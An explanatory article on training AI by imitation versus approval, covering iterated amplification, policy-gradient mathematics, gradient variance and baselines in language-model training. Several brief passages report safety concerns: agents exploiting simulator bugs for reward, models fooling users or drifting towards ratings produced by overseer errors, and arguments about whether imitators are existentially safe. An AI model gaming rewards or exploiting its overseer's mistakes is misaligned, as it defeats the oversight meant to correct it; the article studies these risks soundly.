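# Training by imitation and training by approval: variance, hard exploration and important actions

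## Demonstrations, ratings and iterated amplification

Imitation and approval are two objectives for training an AI model under an overseer, the person or system that supervises the training. With imitation, the overseer shows what to do, and training brings the model's behaviour closer to the overseer's. With approval, the model acts first, the overseer rates what it did, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. The comparison goes back to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's work in the mid-2010s on a training scheme that became iterated amplification. It also comes up whenever developers train a language model on written examples and then on ratings.

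A computer can count the points in a game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order, but no program can score most practical tasks. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Dario Amodei noted that a human overseer can often supply the training signal instead, either by performing the task or by judging the AI's attempt at it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the question "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" An overseer training a model to answer it could give a demonstration by writing out an answer, for example that about six million people live in Denmark, each eats perhaps one pineapple a year, and a pineapple spends about two weeks in storage, so the country holds roughly 230,000 pineapples at any moment. To give a rating, the overseer scores an answer the model wrote,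 say 0.7 out of 1 for sensible working with a doubtful figure for consumption. The overseer can also read two of the model's answers and pick the better one. Unlike a demonstration, which provides a complete answer, a rating provides only a number or a choice about answers the model produced.

In both cases researchers describe the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the question and the action is the answer. *Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations. The training program adjusts the model to make the overseer's answer to each question more probable, using thousands of pairs of questions and answers. If the training generalises, the model will also produce estimates in the same style for bananas in Norway.

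An approval-based objective needs a different procedure, because the overseer can rate an answer only after the model has produced it. The usual choice is a *policy gradient*, a kind of reinforcement learning. The program samples an answer from the model, obtains a numerical *reward* (here, the overseer's rating), and makes that answer more or less probable depending on the reward. This usually takes more samples than a person can score, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the overseer's ratings and use it to score most of the samples.

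Demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, while a rater needs to be able to recognise good work. Leike and colleagues based their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as giving it. If the user also wants an explanation, they argued, judging is again easier than answering.

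### Approving an action and rewarding an outcome

An overseer can rate an action when the model takes it, or wait and rate the result. Christiano's early proposals were about rating actions. His "approval-directed" agent would estimate the rating the overseer would give each available action after thinking about it at length, and take the action with the highest estimate. An action's later consequences affect its rating only to the extent that the overseer foresees them.

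Suppose the pineapple model has a longer job, in which it searches trade statistics, writes to a supermarket chain and then reports a figure. An overseer who approves actions scores each search and each email by how sensible it looks at the time. An overseer who rewards outcomes waits for the figure and scores that, perhaps by comparing it with a customs count. The training algorithm then has to determine which earlier steps contributed to the score, a problem that reinforcement learning researchers call *credit assignment*.

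Leike and colleagues pointed out that an overseer who approves single actions has to do the credit assignment, since they must already know which steps lead to good outcomes. When the overseer rewards outcomes, the algorithm does the credit assignment, and training can find steps that the overseer would never have suggested. Their example was Move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Rewarding outcomes also lets an agent score well by exploiting a bug in a simulator. They described an agent as *myopic* if it maximises only the reward for its present step. Such an agent gains nothing from a plan whose reward comes later, so they thought it might be less prone to some kinds of unwanted behaviour, though it would also perform less well.

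In question answering, the distinction between approving an action and rewarding an outcome depends on what counts as an action. If the whole answer is one action, a rating of it is approval of that action. But a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and if each word is an action, the same rating arrives after perhaps several hundred actions and works as a reward for their outcome. Both descriptions fit the same training run, so it helps to check which one an author means.

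### Imitation beyond behavioural cloning

In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) called imitation a dominant way of training machine learning systems, although few researchers thought of their work that way. Object recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures, and translation systems copy human translators. This training is close to behavioural cloning, because the system receives an input together with what a person did with it and learns to do the same.

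*Inverse reinforcement learning* aims at the same behaviour by a longer route. It uses demonstrations to infer the reward function, or rule for scoring behaviour, that the demonstrator seems to be maximising. Reinforcement learning can then train a model on that function. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon called this route indirect and often slow, and proposed a framework that extracts a policy directly from the demonstrations. One version of it resembles a generative adversarial network, a pair of models that train against each other. In such a scheme, a *discriminator* learns to tell the overseer's behaviour from the model's, and the model earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the overseer's. In the pineapple case, the discriminator would take an answer and predict whether the overseer or the model had written it.

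The overseer rates nothing in this arrangement, but the training still uses reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's prediction as the reward. "Imitation" is therefore best used for the goal of behaving like the overseer, and "behavioural cloning" for one algorithm for reaching that goal. Participants in the debate did not always distinguish the two, and one conceded, when challenged, that he had used "imitation learning" for both.

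### Iterated amplification

Demonstrations and ratings both fail when a task is too complicated for the overseer to perform or to judge. OpenAI gave the design of a transit system and the security of a large computer network as examples. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for such cases. The scheme rests on two assumptions: a person who cannot manage the whole task can still break it into smaller parts, and can deal with very small parts unaided. It then proceeds in rounds:

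1. The overseer trains a first model on small questions, such as the population of Denmark.
2. The overseer takes a harder question, splits it into subquestions, passes these to copies of the model and combines the replies. For the pineapples, one copy estimates the population, another the yearly consumption per person and a third the time in storage. This is the *amplification* step: the overseer and the copies together can answer questions that neither could answer alone.
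3. The designers train a new model to answer the harder question directly, without the subquestions. This is *distillation*, which turns a slow assisted overseer into one fast model.
4. The overseer uses copies of the new model as assistants and moves on to harder questions still.

AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, learned Go through a loop similar to iterated amplification. A neural network proposes moves, a slow search uses them to find better ones, and the network is then trained to predict the search's choices. The rules of Go provide a training signal by determining who has won. Iterated amplification starts without such a signal, as OpenAI noted, and has to build one from human help with small pieces of a task.

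Distillation can train the new model on demonstrations or ratings, because the assisted overseer can produce both. The overseer can answer a question, such as how many pineapples there are in Denmark, to give the new model a demonstration to copy, or it can rate the new model's own answer. It can split up the rating as easily as the answering, for example by having one assistant check the population figure while another checks the arithmetic. Leike and colleagues treated two proposals as instances of the same framework. In one, a model imitates an expert's reasoning, including the subquestions. In the other, their own *recursive reward modelling*, the user only evaluates outcomes, with help from agents produced by earlier rounds of reward modelling.

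The choice of training signal matters more in iterated amplification than in ordinary training, because each distilled model assists the next overseer. If distillation introduces a flaw in one round, the next overseer has a flawed assistant.

Christiano usually named reinforcement learning as the intended method of distillation when he described iterated amplification, but the first experiments used only supervised learning. OpenAI tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, with an algorithmic training signal instead of a human one. The models did about as well as models trained directly on the correct answers. This was evidence that the scheme can work with demonstrations on problems with neat solutions, but the experiments did not test ratings or real overseers.

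### The outline of the debate

Early on, in *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed, and used a block-stacking robot as his example. He fell back on maximising a score, but still hoped that someone could repair direct imitation. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he wrote that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits very powerful ones, which can reproduce what a person does. He thought practical systems would probably be strong in some respects and weak in others, so he looked for a procedure with the advantages of both methods.

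He also put the question in a more general form, as the problem of *reward engineering*, a phrase he took from Daniel Dewey. An agent acts in an open-ended environment, and each episode leaves a transcript. The designers must turn the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1, and they may consult an overseer who is smarter than the agent as often as they like. How should they compute the reward, so that the agent does best by making good decisions? Christiano knew of three basic approaches:

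- **Direct supervision.** The overseer evaluates the agent's transcript, or compares two transcripts, and the agent learns to maximise the evaluation. This is an approval-based objective.
- **Imitation learning.** The overseer produces transcripts, and the agent learns to produce similar ones, for instance by fooling a discriminator.
- **Inverse reinforcement learning.** The designers infer a reward function from the overseer's transcripts and use it to evaluate the agent.

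He saw significant difficulties in all of them. He observed that an inferred reward function plays much the same role as a direct supervisor and so has the same problems. Unless someone found a way around this, he considered direct supervision more promising than inferring a reward function.

In 2019 William Saunders compared the imitation and reinforcement learning versions of iterated amplification and wrote out a training update for each. He was most optimistic about systems that could combine them. He later said he would use imitation as much as possible and approval only where necessary. Evan Hubinger, who wrote of "imitative" and "approval-based" amplification, favoured the imitative kind for safety reasons. Christiano and Ought, a non-profit gathering evidence on the scheme's assumptions, moved from imitation towards approval, according to a participant in their correspondence. Leike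 and colleagues also preferred ratings. They thought imitation was unlikely to be competitive in the longer term, but valued it as an intermediate step because imitators might serve as research assistants.

Researchers still debate whether imitation is safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replied to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could threaten human extinction. One of the six came from Christiano and another from Hubinger et al., so people who preferred imitation did not always believe it was free of danger.

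Developers of language models now usually apply the two objectives in sequence. A model first learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly written by people, which is already loosely imitation. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and afterwards apply reinforcement learning to answers that the model samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers reinforcement learning from human feedback and its use for reasoning models, including rewards from preferences and objectives that rely on a verifier, such as a program that checks the answer. Preference rewards are approval in the sense used here. A verifier that checks only the final number in a mathematics problem rewards an outcome, so a correct result gets full marks even if an overseer would have objected to the working.

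## How the two updates work and whether they aim at the same thing

A training program changes a model in many small steps. At each step it computes a gradient, which is the direction to move the model's parameters in order to raise some quantity fastest, and moves them a short way in that direction. Behavioural cloning and the policy gradient use the same basic step:

change in parameters = η × w × ∇ log p(x)

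Here x is an answer to the question at hand, and p(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The symbol ∇ means "the gradient of", so ∇ log p(x) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The number η is a small step size and w is a weight. The methods differ in who writes x and in the value of w:

- Behavioural cloning takes x from the overseer and sets w = 1.
- REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, samples x from the model and sets w = r(x), the overseer's rating of that answer.

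Davis and Recht (2025) remarked in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning of language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

The rating is the right weight because of what an approval-based objective maximises, namely the average rating of the model's answers, Σ p(x) r(x). Its gradient is

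∇ Σ p(x) r(x) = Σ r(x) ∇p(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) ∇ log p(x)

The last step uses a rule from calculus, ∇ log p(x) = ∇p(x) / p(x). The final sum is the average of r(x) ∇ log p(x) over answers the model samples, so the program can estimate it from a few samples.

If ratings run from 0 to 1, even a sloppy answer rated 0.2 becomes more probable when the model samples it. Over many samples it still becomes less probable, because better answers get a larger push and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Consider a simple policy that has one adjustable score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that the average push on the score of answer x is p(x) × (r(x) − r̄), where p(x) is the answer's probability, r(x) is its rating and r̄ is the average rating of the model's answers. If r̄ is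 0.5, the sloppy answer's score falls.

### Why a single rating still needs reinforcement learning

Saunders, writing as William_S (2019), presented his two updates for iterated amplification in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. In the comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why anyone would want reinforcement learning there. Reinforcement learning is usually difficult because credit must be assigned over many steps, but in approval-based training each episode ends once the overseer rates a single answer.

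Part of the reason is that nobody can differentiate the rating. Ordinary gradient methods would require the program to know how the rating responds to a tiny change in the answer. But "two weeks in storage" can only become "three weeks" in one jump, and a human overseer returns a number without a derivative. Shah described REINFORCE as the standard method for a reward signal that "you cannot differentiate through". REINFORCE needs only the gradient of the model's log-probability, which the program can always compute. Replacing the human with a reward model doesn't remove the difficulty, since the model being trained still has to pick definite words before anything can score them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a workaround for the same obstacle in tasks where a program checks the final answer.

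With ten possible moves in an Atari game, the overseer could rate all ten and the program could compute the average rating exactly. A hundred-word answer with 10,000 options for each word has 10⁴⁰⁰ versions, so the program has to sample. Christiano was willing to call the problem a "contextual bandit", the usual name for a task with one situation, one action and one reward. But he replied to Shah that the algorithm still needs REINFORCE, with a baseline to reduce noise, because the model outputs its answer one word at a time.

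Shah then restated the problem so that each word is an action. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and only the action that ends the answer receives the overseer's rating.

Both updates are sums over words, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) writes the cloning gradient this way, with a weight of 1 on every term, so a demonstration supplies a separate target at each position. In REINFORCE, every word of the answer carries the same rating. If the pineapple model starts from a wrong population figure and then multiplies correctly, a rating of 0.3 applies equally to the wrong figure and the correct arithmetic. The program can learn which part was at fault only from other samples, some of which have the right figure.

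### When the overseer approves only one answer

Suppose the overseer rates a single answer x* at 1 and everything else at 0. All the terms of the approval gradient vanish except one, which leaves

average approval gradient = p(x*) ∇ log p(x*) = p(x*) × cloning gradient

where the cloning gradient is the one for a demonstration of x*. Both gradients point the same way, but the approval gradient is shorter by a factor of p(x*). If the model gives x* a probability of 0.001, the approval gradient is a thousand times smaller. On average, 999 of every 1,000 sampled answers get a weight of 0 and leave the model as it was. The remaining one produces exactly the step that cloning takes every time.

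For the simple policy with one score per answer, the average push on the score of x* is 1 − p(x*) under cloning and p(x*) × (1 − p(x*)) under approval:

| Probability of x* | Cloning | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Cloning has the most effect when the model almost never gives the approved answer. Training by approval has the most effect when the model gives that answer half the time, and very little when the answer is either rare or nearly certain. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises cloning for giving every demonstration the same weight however competent the model already is, but the gradient which that weight multiplies shrinks as the model learns the answer.

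Since p(x*) ∇ log p(x*) equals ∇p(x*), approval raises the probability of the approved answer, while cloning raises the logarithm of that probability. When there are several questions, the two objectives can therefore rank improvements differently. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 on one question adds 2.3 to the log-probability but only 0.009 to the probability. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 on another adds 0.59 to the log-probability and 0.4 to the probability. If a model could make only one of these improvements, improving on the question it nearly always gets wrong would increase the cloning objective more, while improving on the one it already gets right half the time would increase the approval objective more.

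With a single question there is no such conflict, because whatever raises a probability also raises its logarithm. Davis and Recht added that a sufficiently flexible model could reach probability 1 on every question, in which case the choice of scale wouldn't affect the optimum either. When there are many questions, they found the practical effect of rescaling hard to predict, and they saw no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain probability.

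Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, apply the identity in reverse, treating cloning as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for matching the expert's answer and an extra weight of 1/p(x). They considered this weight a defect because it becomes very large when the model gives the expert's answer a low probability, which they thought makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare matches. They proposed multiplying the cloning loss on each word by the model's probability of that word, so that training raises the probability of each demonstrated word instead of its logarithm.

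They trained models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Ordinary cloning raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the modified version raised it to 31.6%. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, ordinary cloning raised it from 1.2% to 3.2%, and the modified version raised it to 4.7%. The explanation seems weaker than the results, because the weight of 1/p(x) applies to an answer that the model samples with probability p(x). The two cancel on average, and the cloning push in the table never exceeds 1. The experiments do support the claim that these models learned more from the demonstrations when improbable words had less influence.

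*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, treats the same factor as an advantage of likelihood training, because the factor puts more emphasis on questions the model rarely gets right. (The paper's own method lies between the two objectives.) The two judgements are compatible because p measures different things. In this paper, p is the chance that the model writes any correct answer, so a low value indicates a question it has yet to learn. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, p is the chance of the next word in one particular solution, and a low value may only mean that the expert phrased a step differently.

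### The optimum of each objective

When the overseer finds more than one answer acceptable, cloning and approval no longer have the same optimum. Let o(x) be the probability that the overseer would write answer x, and p(x) the probability that the model would. Averaged over many demonstrations, cloning maximises Σ o(x) log p(x), which is largest when p(x) = o(x) for every answer, so the ideal clone gives each answer as often as the overseer does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the training data and the model.

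The approval objective, Σ p(x) r(x), is largest when all the probability is on the highest-rated answer. If several answers tie for the highest rating, any split of the probability among them is equally good.

Suppose an overseer estimates the number of pineapples in Denmark from consumption 60% of the time, from import statistics 30% of the time, and otherwise writes that nobody knows. The overseer would rate these answers 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3. A perfect clone reproduces the 60/30/10 split and averages 0.69. A model that maximises approval uses import statistics every time and gets 0.8, so the overseer rates it higher than the clone even though it no longer behaves like the overseer.

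Korbak and colleagues called this concentration on the top answer "distribution collapse" and considered it a flaw in the objective. They stressed that it would happen even with perfect exploration and ratings that captured human preferences exactly. How much it matters depends on the task. They acknowledged a case for caring only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but noted that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

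Developers often make the optimum less extreme by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a constant β. The best policy then gives each answer x a probability proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), where p₀ is the starting model and r(x) is the reward. If the pineapple model starts as a perfect clone and β is 0.1, it ends up using import statistics about 58% of the time and consumption about 42%, and hardly ever gives the answer that nobody knows.

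A policy gradient can also learn a whole distribution with a different reward. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" in 70% of similar cases. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, a model gets the most reward on average by always answering "yes". *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model whose reward also subtracts the probability it gave to its chosen answer. On average, the update reduces the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities, so the optimum in this example is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". Over three training runs, this method reached 71.6% to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for supervised training. In each run, the model's stated confidence was somewhat closer to its actual accuracy than with supervised training.

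*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training a reward model on people's comparisons and then applying reinforcement learning gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to those comparisons. The proof requires exact optimisation, and reward models and policies that can represent the same set of reward functions. The reinforcement learning objective must also include a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, since without it the policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring one. Both routes start from comparisons, so the theorem does not show that a clone of the overseer's demonstrations is equivalent to a model trained on ratings, and it does not contradict the difference between the optima.

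### Saunders's correspondence claim

Saunders argued that imitation and reinforcement learning would nevertheless lead to the same place in iterated amplification. His imitation update for a given question went like this:

1. Take the current model's answer as the best so far.
2. Sample many other answers from the set of possible ones, ask the amplified overseer how good each one is, and keep the one with the highest rating.
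3. Adjust the model to make that answer more probable.

His alternative was REINFORCE with the amplified overseer's rating as the weight. He claimed that, with a perfect distillation algorithm and unlimited computation, both updates converge on the answer that the amplified overseer rates highest. Using reinforcement learning would therefore not change which tasks the system could perform, and the choice between the updates would depend on practical matters such as speed.

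He wrote the gradient in his imitation update as ∇p(x*), without the logarithm. Taken literally, this is the average approval gradient when the overseer approves only x*, including the factor that makes it tiny when x* is improbable. Leaving out the logarithm affects how fast training goes but not where it ends up.

The claim needs a proof for REINFORCE, because an algorithm that only moves toward higher reward can get stuck before it reaches the highest possible reward. Mei and colleagues proved it for the simple policy with one score per answer, assuming that updates use the exact gradient. After t updates, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. If c is 0.001, this formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after 100 million updates, though training may get there much sooner.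 *Small steps no more* (2025) describes later proofs that cover updates from sampled answers.

These results do not carry over directly to a large network, where every answer depends on the same parameters. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a question is close to zero whenever the ratings of the model's answers barely vary, even if all the answers are bad. Saunders's claim may well be true in the limit, but training can make almost no progress for a very long time.

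The commenters objected to the imitation half. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why an imitator should look for the highest-rated answer at all. An overseer might deliberately search only a few possibilities for safety, and so give an answer that isn't the one it would rate highest. He suggested that the distilled model should then reproduce the limited search. Shah agreed that the procedure didn't sound like imitation learning. He called it reinforcement learning by random search plus gradients, since replacing the overseer's rating with any reward function would give an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For actual imitation, he suggested asking the amplified overseer many questions and training the model on the answers.

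Shah's classification fits a common way of describing reinforcement learning. AIhub's *reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (2020) explains that many reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between finding good data and doing supervised learning on it, as Saunders's three steps do.

Saunders replied that he meant an overseer who was free to do anything, including searching all possible answers for the one with the highest score. A faithful imitator of that overseer would also give the highest-scoring answer, so imitation permits this behaviour by default. Designers could instruct the overseer to search less, but he thought this might be hard to do without making the system less capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe limited search would look like.

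Shah seems right about the algorithm, and Saunders about what imitation allows. The two methods have the same optimum if the overseer always demonstrates the answer it would rate highest, which it could do with unlimited time to search. An overseer who stops searching early demonstrates answers it would rate below the best, and a model cloned from those demonstrations does the same. REINFORCE keeps moving past that point towards higher ratings, including any that come from errors in the overseer's judgement. Saunders thought his imitation version shared this danger.

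Whether training by approval can reproduce imitation also depends on the overseer. A designer can give a reward of 1 when the model's answer matches the overseer's demonstration and 0 otherwise. If the overseer always answers a question in the same way, the best policy under this reward copies the overseer exactly. But the overseer who estimates pineapples from consumption 60% of the time would produce a model that uses consumption every time, because that answer matches most often.

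## How noisy each training signal is

The gradients compared so far are averages over all the demonstrations an overseer might give, or all the answers a model might sample. A training program estimates this average from a batch of demonstrations or answers, and another batch would give a different estimate. The *variance* of a one-sample estimate is the average squared distance between that sample's gradient and the true average.

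Averaging the gradient over n independent samples divides its variance by n. The typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With too few samples, much of each step moves the parameters in directions unrelated to the task. We can compare signals by the number of samples needed to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the average gradient, which is 100 × single-sample variance ÷ (average gradient)².

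### A choice between two actions

Suppose the pineapple model can either attempt an estimate, which the overseer rates 1, or write that nobody knows, which the overseer rates 0. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and attempts the estimate with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one.

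A faultless demonstrator always shows the good action, so the cloning gradient is always 1 − p and has no variance. Under approval training, the model samples the good action with probability p and gets a gradient of 1 − p. Otherwise, the rating and the gradient are both 0. The mean gradient is p(1 − p), as before, and the variance is p(1 − p)³.

Developers usually subtract a *baseline*, or reference value, from the rating to reduce this variance. The mean stays the same, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. The baseline is usually the average rating, which is p here. The weight is then 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one, and the variance becomes p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)².

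The table gives the number of samples needed for a typical error of 10%. It includes a second demonstrator, who shows the good action only 60% of the time.

| p | Faultless demonstrator | Demonstrator right 60% of the time | Ratings, no baseline | Ratings, baseline p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 69 | 9,900 | 9,701 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 96 | 900 | 711 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 267 | 233 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2,400 | 100 | 1 |
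| 0.9 | 1 | 267, towards the bad action | 11 | 711 |

At p = 0.01, the noise comes from whether the good action is sampled. About one sample in a hundred gives a gradient of 0.99 and the rest give 0. The baseline changes these values to 0.9801 and 0.0001, which barely reduces the noise. At p = 0.5, the baseline removes all the variance, because successes and failures both shift probability toward the good action with a gradient of 0.25. Above p = 2/3, the baseline increases the noise, because the rare failures now produce large gradients.

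The constant baseline that minimises variance is a weighted average of the ratings rather than the plain average. Each rating is weighted by the squared length of that sample's log-probability gradient. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which comes from earlier work. In the two-action example this baseline is 1 − p, and every sample then gives exactly p(1 − p), so the variance is zero even at p = 0.01.

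This works because there are only two actions, so if one fails, the other must be good. If a policy instead has one adjustable score for each of 1,000 equally likely answers, and only one answer is good, the formula sets the baseline to the average rating, 0.001. Subtracting it removes only about 0.1% of the variance. Most language tasks are closer to this second case. A baseline also cannot enlarge the average gradient, which at p = 0.01 is a hundredth of the cloning gradient.

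Ratings can be a cleaner signal than demonstrations when the demonstrator makes mistakes. If the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, the cloning gradient has a mean of 0.6 − p and a variance of 0.24. At p = 0.5, the mean is only 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.49 per demonstration, so ratings are cleaner even without a baseline. At p = 0.01, demonstrations are still far better than ratings, because the model almost never attempts an estimate and 60% of the demonstrations show it one.

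The noise persists even after the clone has nothing left to learn. At p = 0.6 the mean gradient is zero, but single demonstrations keep pushing p up and down. The essay *bits per sample* describes the same problem late in the training of language models on ordinary text. A sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is" has no predictable ending, but the model still receives a gradient towards whatever the writer put. As the model learns the predictable words, the unpredictable ones make up more of the signal.

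Writing as William_S, Saunders had expected a similar division. He thought the imitation update could converge faster when human data gave the model a good starting point, because the model wouldn't have to explore. He expected REINFORCE to be faster when that starting point was suboptimal or when the model struggled to reproduce the demonstrations exactly.

The table assumes that the overseer never misjudges an action. In Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, people who compared model-written summaries agreed nearly 80% of the time. If one summary in each pair was better and people made mistakes independently, 80% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 11% of the time. In the two-action example, that error rate raises the number of ratings needed. With the baseline, the number rises from 1 to 67 at p = 0.5. Without the baseline,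 it rises from 9,900 to about 14,700 at p = 0.01. More ratings can average out independent mistakes, but not an error that every rater shares.

### One rating for a long answer

Suppose an answer consists of 100 choices like this one. The model gets each right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the overseer's rating is the fraction it got right. One faultless demonstration gives the exact gradient because it provides a target for every choice. With ratings and no baseline, the program needs about a million answers to reach the 10% standard. Subtracting the average rating of 0.5 reduces this to 9,900.

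Even with the baseline, ratings remain noisy because each choice changes the rating by only 0.01, while luck on the other 99 choices typically moves it by 0.05. Li and colleagues explain that the noise grows with the length of the text, because each word adds a random term to the gradient.

*Step-by-step ratings* reduce this noise. If the overseer marks each of the 100 choices separately, the program can weight each choice by its own mark, and with a baseline of 0.5 a single answer gives the exact gradient. The program can also stop crediting a choice for marks that came before it. Li and colleagues calculate that this method, called *reward-to-go*, roughly halves the reward noise when rewards arrive throughout an answer. It has no effect when the only reward comes at the end. Step-by-step ratings take more work and require an overseer who can tell a good step from a bad one before seeing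 the result.

A *value function* is meant to provide a similar benefit using only final ratings. It is a second model, trained to predict the final rating from a partial answer. If its prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.3 when the pineapple model writes a wrong population figure, the program can attribute the loss to that figure rather than to the later arithmetic. In the 100-choice example, a perfect value function would move its prediction up or down by 0.005 after each choice, and using these changes as weights would remove all the variance. Christiano had this kind of baseline in mind in his reply to Shah.

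Real value functions have errors, but the average gradient is still correct if the program uses the value function only as a baseline. *Bootstrapping*, which replaces part of the actual outcome with the value function's prediction, reduces the noise further, but errors in the prediction can bias the average gradient. Collecting more answers does not remove this bias.

A method that needs less computation samples several answers to the same question and uses their ratings as baselines for one another. Suppose four pineapple answers receive 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The *leave-one-out* estimator compares each answer with the average of the other three, so the weights are 0.4, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.4. The program then averages the four weighted gradients, which further reduces the noise. A running average over all questions would be a worse baseline, since a rating of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard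 question and poor on an easy one. The leave-one-out method requires extra sampling. When every answer gets the same rating, as usually happens on tasks with almost no successes, all the weights are zero.

### Variance in language-model training

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues questioned whether language models needed all the protection from noise built into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time. PPO uses a value function and limits how far each update can move the model. It was designed for agents that often started from random parameters. A language model has already learned to put most of its probability on a few plausible next words, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected much less variance.

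One study varied how heavily PPO relies on the value function's predictions. Reward was highest when PPO used the full outcome, and fell steadily as it put more weight on the predictions. The study also compared algorithms on dialogue and summarisation with several Llama and Pythia models. A basic policy gradient beat PPO's win rate, the share of comparisons its answers won, by 3.2% to 20.3%, and leave-one-out also did better than PPO. In these experiments, the bias from the value function did more damage than the noise it removed would have done.

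Li and colleagues found that noise was again a serious problem in training on long mathematical solutions. Some of their runs improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly grew and performance collapsed. Their models wrote up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), and some also ran code over as many as five turns. Ahmadian and colleagues had worked with dialogue replies and short summaries. The difference in length probably explains much of the disagreement, since the variance grows with every word.

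The usual baseline for such training is the average reward of a group of answers. Li and colleagues object that this treats all the answers as equally informative, although some have much larger gradients than others. Their method calculates a separate baseline for each position in the answer, weighting each answer's reward by its total squared gradient up to that position. The answers that could cause the most noise therefore have the most influence on the baseline. Calculating exact gradients for every word would take too much computation, so the method approximates them from the model's output probabilities, and a word the model was almost certain to write adds almost nothing to the total.

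On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, this method reached 30.3% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 25.3% for GRPO, a widely used algorithm with a group-average baseline. With a Qwen2.5-7B model that could run code, this method reached 28.1% and GRPO 18.5%. Part of that second gap may reflect GRPO's weakness in that setting, since SimpleTIR, which discards invalid answers, reached 26.7%. Each score is the best its run achieved at any point, so collapsing later did not lower GRPO's scores. With 4 answers per question, this method performed about as well as with 32 and used roughly a third as many tokens.

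Other researchers have also looked for better baselines recently. According to *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), the variance-minimising baseline takes a lot of computation, so most methods predict the expected reward instead. In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) combined a variance-minimising baseline with a step size that depends on the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. Each change improved Qwen3-4B-Base on its own, and combining them worked best.

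### Information per episode

Ratings can also look inefficient when measured in bits. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p. According to *bits per sample*, seeing that answer in a demonstration provides −log₂ p bits. A pass or fail on a sampled answer provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass or fail result provides at most 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At a success rate of 1%, a demonstration provides 6.6 bits and a pass or fail result only about 0.08. At 90%, the result provides more, with 0.47 bits compared with 0.15 from the demonstration. According to the essay, this advantage at high success rates matters little for a model that starts with no skill, because it spends most of its training at success rates far below 50%.

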